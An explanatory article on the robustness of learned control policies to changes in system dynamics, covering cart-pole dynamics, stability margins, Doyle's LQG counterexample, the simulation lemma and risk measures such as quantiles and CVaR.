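# Robustness of learned controllers to changes in system dynamics: reliability versus expected reward

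## What is a learned controller, and what can change in the system it runs?

A learned controller is a rule, found by training, for steering a machine or a simulated system. In training, a program tries commands, scores the results and adjusts the rule until the scores stop improving. An engineer who designs a controller by hand instead derives the rule from the physics of the system. The learned rule is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Learned controllers walk four-legged robots over difficult terrain and have beaten human champions at drone racing, according to a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

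Most of this training takes place in simulators. A controller may need thousands or tens of thousands of trials before it works at all (Patwardhan and Wang, 2019, *Proximal Reliability Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*), and a real machine would crash in many of them. But no machine behaves exactly like its simulator, and machines change as they wear, carry new loads or break. A controller with an excellent score in training may therefore have to run a system that responds differently to the same command.

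### The cart-pole and its feedback loop

The standard example in the field is the cart-pole. A cart runs along a track and carries a pole on a free hinge, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, described the version that researchers still use. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the task's page in a common software library, gives the details:

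- The state s consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity.
- The action a is a push of fixed strength, to the left or to the right.
- The reward is 1 for every step.
- The run (or episode) ends when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps.

At each step the controller reads the state and picks a push, and the physics produces the next state s′, which the controller reads in turn. This is a feedback loop: every push alters what the controller has to deal with next. The law that turns the present state and action into the next state is the system's dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets out the cart-pole's dynamics as a deterministic update, s′ = f(s, a), which computes accelerations and advances the state by one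 small time step. The pole's angular acceleration is

θ̈ = (g sin θ − α cos θ) / [ l (4/3 − m_p cos² θ / (m_c + m_p)) ], with α = (F + m_p l θ̇² sin θ) / (m_c + m_p),

where F is the push, g is gravity, m_c and m_p are the masses of cart and pole, and l is half the pole's length. A similar formula gives the cart's acceleration.

Patwardhan and Wang use a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole 1 metre long, a push of 10 newtons and steps of 0.02 seconds. One push on an upright pole at rest then changes its angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second. Doubling the pole's length at the same mass reduces this change to about 0.15. The longer pole also falls more slowly, because l divides both terms of the formula. But the cart accelerates as hard as before, so each correction of the pole's angle uses more track. A controller with its timing tuned to the 1-metre pole therefore pushes at the wrong times.

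### Expected reward and the Markov decision process

The mathematical model of such a loop is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P, rewards r and a starting distribution p₀. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The cart-pole's four numbers meet this condition, but the angle alone would not, because a pole at rest and a pole swinging fast through the vertical have the same angle and will move very differently.

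A controller, or policy, is a rule π that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. (On real machines it has to work from sensor readings, which may show the state only partly or with noise.) Running π produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their sum is the return. Many methods weight later rewards less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

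The discount keeps the sum finite when a run has no end, and it makes the problem easier to solve, since the computation most algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ). It also gives little weight to late failures. With γ = 0.99, a cart-pole run that lasts all 500 steps has a return of 99.3, and a run in which the pole falls after 300 steps has a return of 95.1.

The return is random because the starting state, the dynamics and sometimes the controller involve chance. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for the controller with the highest expected return, called expected reward here. These methods usually run the current controller many times, estimate how to change the network's weights to raise the average return, adjust the weights slightly in that direction and repeat.

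### What can change

To speak about changed dynamics, it helps to write the physical quantities into the law:

s′ = f(s, a, φ) + w.

Here φ stands for the dynamics parameters, such as mass, friction, length or delay, and w is random noise. Patwardhan and Wang use nearly the same notation, but their φ also includes sensor noise, which affects the controller's readings but not the law of motion. Each value of φ gives one Markov decision process. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) treats the whole family as a single contextual Markov decision process, with φ as the context. The value φ₀ that the designer assumes in training defines the nominal system. A dynamics shift is a difference between the dynamics in use and those in training, and it can enter the law of motion in five ways.

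| What changes | Example in the cart-pole | Effect on the law |
|---|---|---|
| A physical parameter | The pole is longer or heavier | φ takes a new value |
| An outside force | Wind pushes the pole | A new force joins the equation |
| The actuator | The motor delivers 8 newtons for a command of 10 | The system receives an altered action |
| A delay | Each push arrives two steps late | s′ depends on an earlier command |
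| The structure | The hinge seizes, or a second pole sits on top of the first | Another function replaces f |

Other authors classify these changes differently. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, counts changes in physical parameters and outside forces as shifts of the dynamics, but puts actuator errors and delays in separate classes. The disagreement is over where the system begins. If it begins where the command leaves the controller, then motors and cables belong to the system, and all five rows describe changes in its dynamics.

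Experiments most often change physical parameters, and some changes are harder for a controller to handle than others. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) chose pole length for their cart-pole study because very short and very long poles cause different kinds of failure. With gravity or the strength of the push, typically only one extreme is difficult.

A delay changes what the state must include, not just the value of a parameter. If each push arrives two steps late, the cart-pole's four state variables no longer determine what happens next, because two earlier commands have yet to take effect. The process is Markov again only if the state includes those pending commands, so a controller that never receives them has incomplete information.

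The line between a parameter change and a structural change is less firm than the table suggests, because it depends on which parameters the designer chooses to vary. In one experiment, *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) sets the command to one of a robot's actuators to zero after 200 steps, and classes this as a change that continuous dynamics parameters cannot represent. That is true of the parameters used in its training, but if φ had included a separate gain for each motor, a dead motor would have been a gain of zero.

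### When it changes, and when nothing has changed

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates what changes from when it changes. The system may change between training and use, so that the controller faces one unfamiliar but constant system. It may instead change during a run, or at both times.

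Most studies draw the parameters once at the start of a run and hold them constant. Mráz and Biedenkapp object that real payloads shift and real actuators weaken while the machine is working. Their software can make the pole's length oscillate, drift, jump or wander at random within a run, although they use this variation only in training and test every controller at fixed lengths. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) studies abrupt change, in which the parameters keep their nominal values until some moment and then jump to values the controller is not given. The timing matters for any controller that infers the parameters from recent motion, because motion recorded before a jump reflects the old values. If the parameters are constant, even the first second of a run stays informative to the end.

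A shift is a change in the rule that governs the system, so variation under a fixed rule doesn't count. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step. The scene changes at every step, but a shift occurs only if the obstacles begin to move by a different rule, such as two cells per step or at random. Similarly, gusts of wind are ordinary noise for a cart-pole controller that trained with gusts of that strength and frequency, but stronger gusts are a shift.

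The same reasoning applies when the trainer draws a new pole length for every run, a practice known as domain randomisation. If the lengths in use follow the same distribution as in training, averages from training still hold, up to sampling error, even though any single run may have an unfamiliar pole. The averages no longer hold once the lengths in use follow a different distribution, and more training runs from the original distribution will not correct them.

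### Why simulators differ from real machines

A controller trained in a simulator usually faces its first dynamics shift on its first day of use. Gymnasium's cart-pole track, for example, has no friction, unlike any real track. Aljalbout and colleagues list many such simplifications. Simulators usually treat robot links as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate under load. They reduce contact between surfaces to points with a simple friction rule, while real friction varies with speed and real contacts alternate between sticking and slipping. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque at once, but real motors lag, and their power electronics add hundreds of microseconds of delay. Simulators rarely include batteries, although a motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which sags under the sudden loads that require full torque. Wear and temperature then move the machine's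 properties further from the values the engineers measured.

*Physical AI* (2026) lists overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slipping or jamming as signs of these errors. It recommends checking for them directly by replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the machine, then comparing the responses. Training can also make a small error worse, because the controller may come to depend on a flaw in the simulated physics that happens to yield reward.

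Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the dynamics gap from the performance gap. The dynamics gap measures how far the simulator's predictions of the next state are from reality, averaged over the states and actions that occur on the real machine. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a controller's expected reward in the simulator and on the machine. The dynamics gap can be large while the performance gap is small if the controller tolerates the simulator's errors, so the simulator doesn't need to be exact. But a small performance gap doesn't show that a controller is good, because a controller that drops the pole immediately in both places also has almost no gap.

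### Expected reward, success probability and reliability

Two functions make these comparisons precise. The first is the expected reward of controller π on the system with parameters φ:

J(π, φ) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], averaged over runs of π on that system.

The second is the success probability:

p(π, φ) = the probability that a run of π on that system meets a stated yes-or-no requirement.

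For the cart-pole, Patwardhan and Wang limit a run to 200 steps and count it as a success if the controller collects a reward of at least 195. Expected reward and success probability can then rank controllers in opposite orders. For example, a controller that always drops the pole after 190 steps has a higher expected reward without discounting (190) than one that lasts all 200 steps in 90% of runs and drops the pole after 20 steps in the rest (182). But the first controller's success probability is 0, while the second's is 0.9.

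Robustness is how little performance, whether J or p, falls as φ moves away from φ₀. It describes the shape of a curve and needs no opinion about which values of φ are likely. Reliability does need one. It is the success probability under a stated distribution D of operating conditions:

reliability of π = the average of p(π, φ) when φ follows D.

Suppose a cart-pole controller always succeeds with poles between 0.8 and 1.2 metres and always fails outside that range. Patwardhan and Wang let the pole's length vary around 1 metre with a standard deviation of a third of a metre. If only the length varies, and varies like that, the controller's reliability is about 45%. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres it is about 95%, for the same controller with the same robustness. A reliability figure without its distribution therefore says very little. (Some authors, as in *Measuring the Reliability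 of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), also use "reliability" for how consistent the results are from one training run to the next, which is a different property.)

Ordinary training maximises J(π, φ₀), the average reward on the nominal system. The people who depend on the machine mostly want a high probability of success, p(π, φ), at whatever value φ has when the machine runs. The question is how far maximising J(π, φ₀) leads to a high p(π, φ), and whether it would be better to train for the probability of success directly, for many values of φ, or for the worst value of φ.

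## Why can a controller with near-optimal expected reward fail after a small change?

The score that ordinary training maximises, J(π, φ₀), does not measure how steeply expected reward falls as φ moves away from φ₀, so two controllers with almost equal scores can differ greatly in robustness. Nobody can calculate the whole curve of expected reward against φ for most neural-network controllers, although engineers can calculate both the curve and the best possible controller exactly for linear systems with quadratic costs.

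### Linear-quadratic control

A system is linear if its next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, plus noise:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.

Control engineers write x for the state and u for the command, while reinforcement learning uses s and a. The matrices A and B hold the weights, so they correspond to φ. The cart-pole is nearly linear while its pole stays close to upright. Each step has a quadratic cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q sets the penalty for being away from the target state x = 0 and R sets the penalty for strong commands. The reward is minus the cost, so the controller with the highest expected reward has the lowest average cost.

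If the controller can measure the whole state x exactly, the best one is u = −Kx, where K is a fixed matrix obtained by solving the Riccati equation. Engineers call this controller the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).

An example with one state variable in continuous time shows how tolerant it can be. Let the rate of change of x be

ẋ = ax + u, with a > 0,

so that x grows exponentially without control. If the cost is qx² + u², added up over time, the best controller is u = −kx with k = a + √(a² + q). Now suppose that the motor delivers m times the command. The system becomes ẋ = (a − mk)x, and x dies out whenever m is greater than a/k. Since k is at least 2a, any m above ½ is enough. The motor can lose half its strength or become a hundred times stronger, and the controller still works, although the cost function contains no term for robustness.

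### Stability margins

A feedback loop is stable if the effect of a small disturbance dies out. Stability margins measure how much the loop can change before that stops being true:

- The gain margin is the range of factors m by which the command can be multiplied. The unchanged system has m = 1.
- The delay margin is the longest extra delay that the loop tolerates.
- The phase margin expresses a similar tolerance as an angle. It is the largest shift in timing, in degrees of a full cycle, for an oscillation that returns from one trip round the loop with its size unchanged.
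- The disk margin covers changes of gain and phase together. A disk margin of 1.2 means that the loop stays stable for every gain factor between 1/1.2 and 1.2, and for a matching range of phase shifts.

Engineers usually compute margins from a model, but they can also measure them. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) start the machine near its target state, multiply every command by a trial factor (or feed the controller old sensor readings) and check whether the machine stays within set limits. They then use a binary search to find the largest change that keeps it within those limits.

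The one-variable result extends much further in continuous time, where every LQR with a single command tolerates any gain factor above ½ and has a phase margin of at least 60°. But learned controllers act in discrete steps, where this guarantee fails. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state example in which the penalty σ on strong commands is small. Under the optimal controller, one pattern of motion shrinks slowly, to about 1 − √σ of its size at each step. Raising the gain by a fraction 2√σ, or 2% when σ = 0.0001, is enough to make it grow instead.

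### Doyle's counterexample

Few real controllers can measure the whole state. They receive readings y = Cx + v, where C selects or combines some of the state variables and v is sensor noise. If all the noise is Gaussian, this is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, and a controller with two parts achieves the lowest expected cost possible from past readings. The first part, a Kalman filter, runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and repeatedly corrects its state estimate x̂ by a multiple of the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The second part, the LQR gain K, turns the estimate into a command, u = −Kx̂.

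John Doyle published a counterexample in 1978 which proved that this combination has no guaranteed margins at all, even in continuous time. His system has two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The sensor measures only x₁, the command u acts directly only on x₂, and the same noise w disturbs both. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal command is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the filter's estimates of x₁ and x₂. The filter corrects both estimates by d times the prediction error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and σ is the intensity of w relative to the sensor noise.

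Suppose again that the motor delivers m times the command, while the model inside the filter still has m = 1. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

With the nominal motor, the first expression equals 1. Raising m by a small amount subtracts that amount times df, so the gain can rise by at most 1/(df). For q = σ = 1000, f and d are both about 33.7, so df is about 1,135. A motor 0.09% too strong then destabilises the loop, as does one about 2.8% too weak, which violates the second condition. The margins shrink towards zero as q and σ grow. Even in the mildest case, with q and σ close to 0, a 6.25% increase in gain destabilises the loop.

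The controller fails partly because its filter corrects both state estimates equally. This suits the noise w, which pushes both states equally, but an error in the motor's strength pushes only x₂. The expected cost doesn't reflect this mismatch because it averages only over runs in which the motor has exactly its nominal strength.

### Policy search on the same example

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) point out in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the LQG problem is a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations. A learning algorithm that reaches the highest expected reward on Doyle's system must therefore arrive at Doyle's fragile controller. To test how fragile a nearly optimal controller would be, they converted the system to time steps of 0.1 seconds, set both q and σ to 1000 and searched over controllers with four adjustable numbers.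 The search started from 30,000 random points, took 100 gradient steps from each and kept the best result.

| | Optimal controller | Controller from policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 (8.3% higher) |
| Gain factors tolerated | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |
| Disk margin | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

The learned controller earns somewhat less reward and tolerates a gain increase about 16 times as large, but that increase is still only about 1%. A cart-pole motor that delivers 8 newtons for a command of 10 has a gain factor of 0.8, far outside both ranges.

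Venkataraman and Seiler used the model to compute the expected reward and its gradient exactly, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm would estimate them from simulated runs. The small margins therefore result from the objective, not from sampling error. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show which controller a sample-based algorithm would have found with a limited number of runs.

### More noise, or random gains?

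Training with stronger random disturbances makes the controller in Doyle's example less robust. Venkataraman and Seiler report that its margins shrink as the variance of the process noise w grows. In Doyle's formula, a larger σ raises the filter gain d, which lowers the permitted gain increase, 1/(df). Training with process noise need not prepare a controller for an error in the motor's gain, because the two affect the loop differently. Process noise enters from outside and has the same strength whatever the controller does. A gain error causes a disturbance proportional to the command, which travels round the loop and alters the next command.

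Where the noise enters also matters. Lee and colleagues mention "fictitious noise" as a known way to restore robustness. The designer adds noise that the real system doesn't have to the model, and accepts a worse result on the true objective. Loop transfer recovery, a classical version of this method, adds the noise where the command enters, so it resembles an actuator error more closely than Doyle's w does.

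Changing the reward is another option. A smaller penalty on the state reduces f and widens the margins in Doyle's example, while a larger one narrows them. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that the effect of such changes can be hard to foresee in more complex problems, and propose to vary the gain itself in training. They multiply each command by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, and let the search maximise the average reward over these perturbed systems. (This is domain randomisation with a single parameter.)

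With b = 0.1, the gain factor ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, and Doyle's optimal controller is stable in only about a tenth of that range. In the rest, its reward falls without limit, so the search has to find a different controller. Venkataraman and Seiler repeated the search 20 times at each of five levels of b, from 0 to 0.4. As b increased, the disk margin rose and the average reward fell. The designer can choose how much reward to give up for a wider margin, but has to find the trade-off by trial, because the method doesn't include a theory that predicts the margin from b.

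Their other example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10. The optimal controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of only 1.0091. The learned controllers had a simpler form that could not reproduce the optimum. In 25 searches without perturbation, they reached costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, roughly 4% to 18% above the optimum, and disk margins from 1.0131 to 1.31. Controllers with near-optimal costs therefore had tolerances ranging from about 1% to about 30%. Searching with random gains again widened the margins and raised the cost.

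### Is the example too contrived?

Doyle's system has no obvious physical counterpart, and both of its states grow without control. Lee and colleagues concede that their discrete-time variant is contrived, but they expect similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to some combinations of commands and weakly to others. They also built a version that is stable without control, and it becomes fragile at the same rate.

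They measure fragility by how fast the cost rises when the designer works from a slightly wrong model. For a small error e in the assumed strength of the actuator, the extra cost is about ½He². In their variant of Doyle's example, σ is both the variance of the sensor noise and the weight on commands in the cost, and H grows in proportion to σ^(−3/2) as σ approaches 0. Reducing σ to a hundredth of its value therefore multiplies the extra cost of the same modelling error by about 1,000. The optimal cost meanwhile approaches a constant, so a designer who looked only at that cost would not detect the growing fragility.

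The same quantity determines how much data a learning algorithm needs. Lee and colleagues prove that, once the data are plentiful, the worst-case expected extra cost among systems near the nominal one is at least proportional to H/N, where N is the number of recorded runs. This bound applies to every algorithm that uses such recordings to choose a fixed linear controller from a broad class of stabilising ones. Giving the controller a history of past readings, a common way to cope with partial measurements, doesn't avoid the bound.

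Neural-network controllers can also have small stability margins on standard engineering problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) trained controllers with DDPG, TD3, TD-MPC2 and PPO. The reward was the negative of the quadratic cost used by a classical baseline, an LQR that also corrects accumulated tracking error. One task was to position two masses joined by a spring by pushing only one of them. The baseline had a gain margin of 21.15 decibels, which means that its gain could rise more than elevenfold before the system became unstable. The learned controllers had margins of 1.43 to 2.85 decibels, which allow increases of only 18% to 39%. On a chemical-reactor model, the learned controllers had margins of 1.83 to 2.51 decibels, compared with 40 decibels for the baseline.

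The controllers ranked differently when the change was added delay. With the two masses, the learned controllers tolerated 0.25 to 0.52 seconds of extra delay and the baseline only 0.17, while on the reactor the baseline tolerated the most. A controller that is robust to one change can therefore be fragile to another. These numbers are less exact than those for Doyle's example, because gain margins are defined for linear loops and a neural network's gain varies with its input. But they show that training a network on the same reward as an LQR doesn't give it the LQR's margins.

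An earlier experiment on real hardware suggests that stability margins matter in practice. Turchetta and colleagues balanced a Furuta pendulum, a relative of the cart-pole in which a rotating arm replaces the cart. They trained simple four-gain controllers in simulation for reward alone, for reward and delay margin, or for reward and gain margin, then ran five controllers of each type five times on the hardware. The reward-only controllers failed in 80% of runs, the delay-margin controllers in 32%, and the gain-margin controllers in none. Adding 2 grams to the pendulum raised the failure rate to 100% for the reward-only controllers and 84% for the delay-margin controllers, while the gain-margin controllers still had no failures.

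They also trained two controllers directly on the machine, one for reward alone and one for both reward and gain margin. Neither failed with an extra 5 grams. With an extra 9 grams, the reward-only controller failed in all five runs and the other in none. But when the researchers combined the extra 5 grams with noise in the motor and sensors, neither controller failed, and the reward-only one had the higher average reward. Because the comparison used only one controller of each type and five runs per condition, it is weak evidence about averages, though the difference at 9 grams is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

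### How much reward can a small change cost?

If rewards are bounded, a tiny change can do only limited damage, although Doyle's example might suggest otherwise. The limit is known as the simulation lemma, and Lobel and Parr (2024) set out its standard proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Suppose the same fixed controller runs on two systems, one nominal and one changed, with the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. From state s, the next state is s′ with probability P₀(s′) on the nominal system and P₁(s′) on the changed one. The L1 distance between these two distributions is the sum of |P₀(s′) − P₁(s′)| over all s′, and ε is the largest such distance over all starting states s. If ε is 0.01, at most 0.5% of the probability has moved from any starting state, because the sum counts moved probability twice, once where it left and once where it arrived.

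Let V₀(s) and V₁(s) be the expected discounted returns from s on the two systems, and D the largest difference between them. Each return is the reward for the present step plus γ times the average return from the next state. The present reward is the same on both systems, so

V₀(s) − V₁(s) = γ Σ [P₀(s′) − P₁(s′)] V₀(s′) + γ Σ P₁(s′) [V₀(s′) − V₁(s′)].

The second sum is an average of differences, none of which exceeds D. To bound the first, note that V₀ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from V₀ leaves the first sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint, 1/(2(1 − γ)), leaves values no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size, and the sum is then at most ε/(2(1 − γ)). Together these give

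D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a single wrong transition can reduce reward for the rest of the run, and the other because a wrong transition can happen at every step. The bound goes to zero with ε, so expected reward is a continuous function of the transition probabilities. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 49.5 out of a maximum possible return of 100. It guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if ε is about 0.0002 or less.

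The standard proof does exaggerate, because it lets the same probability go astray more than once. Lobel and Parr track how much of the two distributions still overlaps after each step and obtain a limit that no one can improve:

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For the same numbers, this limit is 33.1. A machine with two states, working and broken, reaches it exactly. Under the nominal dynamics, the machine never breaks and earns a reward of 1 per step. Under the changed dynamics, it breaks with probability 0.005 at each step and earns nothing afterwards. This shift of 0.005 in the transition probabilities reduces the expected reward by a third and the probability of surviving 500 steps from 1 to about 0.08.

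Lobel and Parr also cover the case in which a designer finds the best controller for the wrong system. That controller's loss relative to the best controller for the real system is at most twice the bound.

A small physical change often produces a large ε. The standard cart-pole has no noise in its dynamics, so if the motor becomes 1% weaker, the next state is certain to differ slightly. The old and new distributions of the next state then don't overlap, and ε has its maximum value of 2. At that value, the lemma doesn't rule out losing almost the entire return. Noise makes the distributions overlap, but for one variable with Gaussian noise, keeping ε below 0.01 still requires the average next state to move by less than about an eightieth of the noise's standard deviation.

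### Quadratic costs have no upper limit

The proof requires returns to lie in a fixed range, but the quadratic cost of the LQG problem has no maximum. Consider a loop with one state variable, x_{t+1} = c x_t + w_t. If the noise w_t has variance W, the long-run average of x² is W/(1 − c²), which is about 5W for c = 0.9, 50W for c = 0.99 and 500W for c = 0.999. The average is infinite for c ≥ 1.

The same happens to Doyle's controller. Its cost is finite at the nominal gain factor of 1 and grows without bound as the factor approaches 1.0007. The cost is continuous at the nominal system but finite only in a very narrow range of gains around it. If rewards were between 0 and 1 and the discount factor were 0.99, the same instability could reduce the expected discounted return by at most 100.

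Unbounded costs therefore penalize instability heavily, provided that training includes the systems on which it occurs. Discounting weakens this penalty. With γ = 0.99, the discounted quadratic cost stays finite as long as the state grows by less than about 0.5% per step. An oscillation that grows by 0.4% per step is unstable and increases sevenfold in 500 steps, but its discounted cost is finite, so a training algorithm can accept the instability in exchange for improvements elsewhere.

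### Instability that the average hides

Training on a range of systems can also produce an unstable controller if instability lowers the reward only slightly on some of those systems. In *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, Song, Slotine and Pham (2022) trained a controller with PPO to press a simulated peg against a surface at a given position with a given force. The surface's shape and stiffness varied from run to run. A simple feedback rule with a suitable gain solves the task without oscillation or drift, so stable solutions existed.

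PPO's average return levelled off at about −100, which would normally count as successful training. Song and colleagues then ran 8,000 tests at each of several stages of training, with each test lasting 16 seconds instead of the 8 used in training. At most half a percent of the tests at any stage ended with the peg far from its target, oscillating in most cases and drifting away in the others. These failures became more common as training continued. By a stricter count, they rose from 0.06% of tests after 5,000 episodes to 0.14% after 6,000 and 0.85% after 9,000.

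They explain that expected reward weights each system by how common it is, so a controller can score well on average and still be unstable on a rare system. Take the two systems ẋ = −x + u and ẋ = −x + 20u, with the controller u = kx. The first is stable if k < 1 and the second only if k < 0.05, so k = 0.5 is stable on the first and unstable on the second. If the second system is rare enough, and k = 0.5 earns more on the first than a k below 0.05 would, then k = 0.5 has the higher average reward. The drift has another cause. Only 8 seconds earn reward, so a controller can hold the peg near its target for that time and let it drift away afterwards.

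Song and colleagues took the controllers from episode 5,000, when unstable runs were still very rare, and changed the dynamics. They varied the robot's response times and the surface's shape by up to 50%, and the surface's stiffness by up to 100%. Most runs then missed the required accuracy, with force errors of up to about 2.5. A version of PPO with an added stability constraint kept its accuracy, and its force error reached about 0.14 in only 8 of 8,000 runs.

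These shifts were much larger than the fraction of a percent that makes Doyle's controller fail. The only evidence that PPO had reached a local optimum is that its learning curve had levelled off. Song and colleagues also do not establish how often the problem occurs in other tasks. In their task, a designer who looked at the average return, or even at a few hundred test runs, would probably have accepted the controller.

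## How do measures of reliability differ from expected reward?

In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average return hid the rare unstable runs. Other measures of the same returns can reveal such failures, but each leaves something else out. Two invented controllers make the comparison easier:

- Controller A returns 200 on 90% of systems and 20 on the other 10%.
- Controller B returns 175 on every system.

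Let G be a controller's return from one run on a randomly drawn system. For example, G could be the number of steps for which the controller keeps a cart-pole upright.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | E[G] | 182 | 175 |
| Success probability, threshold 170 | P(G ≥ 170) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Success probability, threshold 180 | P(G ≥ 180) | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% quantile | largest c with P(G ≥ c) ≥ 0.95 | 20 | 175 |
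| 20% quantile | largest c with P(G ≥ c) ≥ 0.8 | 200 | 175 |
| 10% CVaR | average of the worst 10% of returns | 20 | 175 |
| 20% CVaR | average of the worst 20% of returns | 110 | 175 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)] | 159 | 175 |
| Worst case | smallest possible G | 20 | 175 |

### Success probabilities and quantiles

If success means a return of at least c, its probability is the threshold probability P(G ≥ c). Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of driving to the airport, where the chance of catching the plane matters more than the expected travel time.

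The ranking of the controllers can depend on the threshold. B is better if success requires G ≥ 170, but it never succeeds if the threshold is 180. Plotting P(G ≥ c) against c shows the probability of success at every threshold. For A, this probability is 1 up to c = 20, 0.9 from there up to 200, and 0 above that. For B, it is 1 up to 175 and 0 above that. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, plots such a curve for the best probability that any controller can achieve at each threshold, and calls the drop in probability at higher thresholds the "price of reliability".

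If returns cannot be negative, expected reward is the area under this curve, as Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Expected reward therefore gives the success probability at every threshold the same weight, including thresholds that no user would choose. For A the area is 20 × 1 + 180 × 0.9 = 182. B's curve is higher than A's by 0.1 between thresholds of 20 and 175, which is worth 15.5 points. A's curve is higher by 0.9 between 175 and 200, which is worth 22.5 points, so A's expected reward is 7 points higher than B's.

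A quantile, also called value at risk (VaR), comes from the same curve with the axes exchanged. The user fixes a probability and looks up the return:

VaR_α = the largest c for which P(G ≥ c) ≥ 1 − α.

Requiring a minimum quantile is thus equivalent to limiting the probability of failure, as *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023) notes. Definitions of the quantile differ where the curve jumps. At exactly 10%, A's quantile is 200 under the formula above, which Petrik (2023) uses in *Safe RL*, but 20 under Farhi's definition, which takes the smallest c with P(G ≤ c) ≥ α.

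Neither the success probability nor the quantile depends on how low the return of a failed run is. If A's bad runs returned −2,000 instead of 20, its expected reward would fall from 182 to −20, but its success probability at 170 would still be 0.9 and its 20% quantile would still be 200. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, therefore consider limits on failure probability suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for tasks where the size of the loss matters. For some tasks, ignoring the size of the loss is an advantage. When the task is to balance a pole, a fall at step 160 is as much a failure as a fall at step 20, and the 140-point difference comes only from how the designer wrote the reward.

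### CVaR, entropic risk and the worst case

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does depend on the size of the failures. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_u over u from 0 to α
= the maximum over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α }.

The worst 10% of A's runs all return 20. Half of the worst 20% return 20 and the other half return 200, so their average is 110. As α goes from 0 to 1, CVaR moves from the worst case to the expected reward (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives both limits). A has a higher CVaR than B only when α exceeds 0.72, which means averaging over nearly three quarters of all runs.

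Petrik warns against the common shortcut of averaging all returns at or below the quantile. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when returns take only a few values. With Petrik's 10% quantile of 200, the shortcut would average all of A's runs and give 182 instead of 20.

CVaR is never higher than the quantile at the same level. A 10% CVaR of at least 170 therefore guarantees at least a 90% probability of a return of 170 or more. The converse is false, since A succeeds 90% of the time but has a 10% CVaR of 20. CVaR does not depend on how good the better runs are, or on how returns vary around their average within the worst fraction. If half of A's bad runs returned 0 and half 40, its 10% CVaR would still be 20.

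The worst-case return ignores probabilities, as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) points out. A's worst-case return would be 20 even if it failed on only one system in a million. Majumdar and Pavone object that a car designed never to crash would never leave the garage.

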